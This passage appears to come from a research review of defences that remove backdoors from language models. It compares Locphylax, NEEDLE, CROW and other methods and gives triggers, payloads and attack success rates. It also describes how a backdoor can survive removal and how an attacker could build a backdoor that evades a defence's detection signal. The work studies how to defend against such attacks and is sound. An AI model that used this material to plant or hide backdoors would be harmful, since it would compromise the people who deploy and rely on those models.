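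The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker's trigger was the token "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" or a passage of Shakespeare, and it made the model begin its verdict on a film review with "Aha". Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate from 96.6% to 4.41%, with almost no effect on accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 73.8%, and Fine-Mixing, which blends the suspect weights with those of the original pretrained model before fine-tuning, reduced it to 18.5%.

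Fine-Mixing dilutes everything the supplier added, so it depends less on finding a trace of the backdoor, but it needs a clean copy of the original model. *Lethe* (2025) also dilutes the backdoor. It trains a separate clean model on a small dataset and merges it with the suspect one.

Locphylax did less well against a backdoor that was triggered by a sentence structure and made the model comply with harmful requests. The backdoor still worked 23% of the time afterward. This may be because a trigger made of ordinary grammar lies closer to normal prompts, but the payload was also different.

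### When removing one backdoor leaves another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied this spread from one backdoor to another more systematically. In each model, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, they planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two made it all uppercase or all lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time, using ordinary text with the trigger inserted and the continuation unchanged.

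In the larger Llama model, training away the German, uppercase or lowercase trigger also suppressed the French one. The same training without triggers had no effect, so further training alone did not cause the suppression. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed any other kind.

To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues compared how two removals change the model's internal components when a given trigger is present:

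distance = Σ | dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c) |, summed over components c.

Here dⱼ(c) is the change in component c when training targets that trigger directly, and dᵢ(c) is the change when training targets a different trigger. Backdoors tended to survive while this distance was large and to fail quite suddenly once it fell below a threshold. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

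This helps explain past results, but a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating the distance requires the trigger. The researchers also point out that their triggers all had the same form. The models may partly have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. If so, the effect might not extend to a trigger such as a topic or a writing style.

### Cancelling one direction, once the trigger is known

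*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes a more precise method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights without any training. NEEDLE requires the trigger, so the defender must first recover it with a tool such as Microsoft's scanner. The method is useful here mainly because it shows how well removal can work when the trigger is known, and because the researchers tested CROW alongside it.

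The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and records the model's activations as it answers. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction b, after the defender removes any part that lies along the ordinary average. The simplest edit would stop the layer from writing anything along b. But b overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, and in one test this simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions and changes each weight matrix W to

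W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²,

where u is the part of b at right angles to all four. This makes bᵀW′ equal to zero, so the matrix no longer writes along b, and leaves what it writes along the refusal directions unchanged. The method edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects for the effects of earlier edits as it goes. In the same test, harmful answers rose by 6 points instead of 14.

The six attacks paired each of two kinds of trigger, the word "BadMagic" and a statement of the current year, with each of three payloads: an insult, a refusal, and a secret key inserted into code. The table gives averages over these attacks for two 4-billion-parameter models. Capability is the change in benchmark scores relative to the backdoored model.

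| Defence | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Capability, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |
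| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | +1.6% | 27.8% | +3.9% |

(BD-VAX trains pairs of clean and backdoored models, uses the differences between them to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model.)

NEEDLE's lead over fine-tuning on triggered prompts, the other method that knows the trigger, comes entirely from the code attacks. NEEDLE reduced their success rate to zero, while fine-tuning left it at 84% to 92%. The comparison was uneven because the code backdoors fired only on coding requests, and NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction while the fine-tuning used general instructions. On the other four attacks, fine-tuning left an average success rate of at most 0.5%, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. On the refusal attacks, however, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9.

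Refusal was the hardest payload for NEEDLE to remove, and the backdoor still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen, because much of what the method would have to cancel is also what it tries to protect. On Gemma, the refusal backdoor's signal was also between 100 and 10,000 times weaker than that of the insult backdoor, whose trigger moved activations about 39 standard deviations along b at one layer. How atypical a backdoor looks evidently depends on its payload as well as its trigger.

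CROW did much worse on Qwen here than in its designers' tests. Kim and colleagues used an α of 5.5 for the insult and refusal attacks, which may have been too low, since Min and colleagues had already found that refusal backdoors can need a higher value. The models were also newer and smaller, which may have mattered too. A defender without the trigger would not have known that CROW was doing worse.

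### How hard were the tests?

| Method | Trace it relies on | Triggers tested | Models | Attack designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-activated changes | One class is unusually easy to reach | Six kinds of image trigger | Image classifiers | Not in the main tests |
| CROW | Abrupt changes between layers | Words and phrases, some combined | 7–13 billion parameters | Untested |
| Locphylax | Triggered prompts lie apart from normal ones | Word, phrase, passage, sentence structure | 7–8 billion | Delayed payload only |
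| NEEDLE | Trigger shifts activations in one direction | Word, statement of the year | 4–12 billion | Untested |

The delayed payload was a weak challenge to Locphylax. The backdoored model wrote a refusal before giving the harmful answer, but this delay doesn't stop triggered prompts from gathering in the last layer. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate to 7.7% in one of the two models. The test was also small. The attack failed on all 26 prompts after Locphylax was applied, but a backdoor that still worked 10% of the time would have about a 6% chance of producing the same result.

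A serious attacker would try to hide the trace that a defence relies on. CROW's consistency loss is easy to compute, so someone who controls training could add it to the attack's objective, much as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a term to evade known defences. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reduce the disruption between layers. *Plato's Form* (2026), whose method suppresses parts of the weights that resemble a typical backdoor, does report tests against adaptive attacks. It also reports that the method did little harm to clean models, which matters because a defender who cannot detect backdoors may have to treat every model.

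In the main tests of the four methods in the table, no one trained the cleaned model further to see whether the backdoor returned. Kim and colleagues list this test as future work. The omission matters because the backdoors that pirate training had suppressed returned along with normal speech. Locphylax has a slight advantage on this point, because its recovery stage trains away the cover phrase "What can I say" and the attacker's payload did not reappear afterwards. But the same stage also taught the model to answer normally on similar prompts, so the old behaviour could still be suppressed rather than removed.

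### What would show that an unknown backdoor is gone?

In all these experiments, the researchers could measure the "unknown" backdoor because they had planted it. A defender cleaning a downloaded model can test only the triggers they know. Suppose the defender plants a backdoor, removes it, and finds that its trigger fails on all 200 test prompts. That trigger is then unlikely to work more than about 1.5% of the time, but the test doesn't measure how often any other trigger works. A defender who trained away the German trigger in the larger Llama model of Bouger and colleagues would have seen it fail while "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked almost every time.

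Blind trials would be better evidence. One team would plant backdoors with many kinds of trigger and payload in some models, including backdoors designed to evade the method, and leave other models clean. A second team, not told which models had backdoors, would apply the method with settings fixed in advance. The first team would then test the real triggers and report each result separately, since an average of 4.41% doesn't show how well the method removes the kind of backdoor that still worked 23% of the time.

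The trial should also continue after the model is cleaned. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a backdoor's features can remain even when the attack success rate is very low, and proposes retuning the cleaned model to try to reactivate them. If the retuning data contain the trigger and payload, the trial also needs a never-backdoored model for comparison, as in the tests of forgetting that Feng and colleagues criticise. A simpler check is to train the cleaned model further on ordinary data.

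Passing such trials would be some reason to trust a method against similar backdoors. Its reliability against a new kind would depend on whether that kind left the same trace. The oblivious defences of Goldwasser and colleagues don't depend on such a trace, because their guarantees hold however the attacker built the model. But nobody has extended these defences to language models or to classifiers of real photographs.
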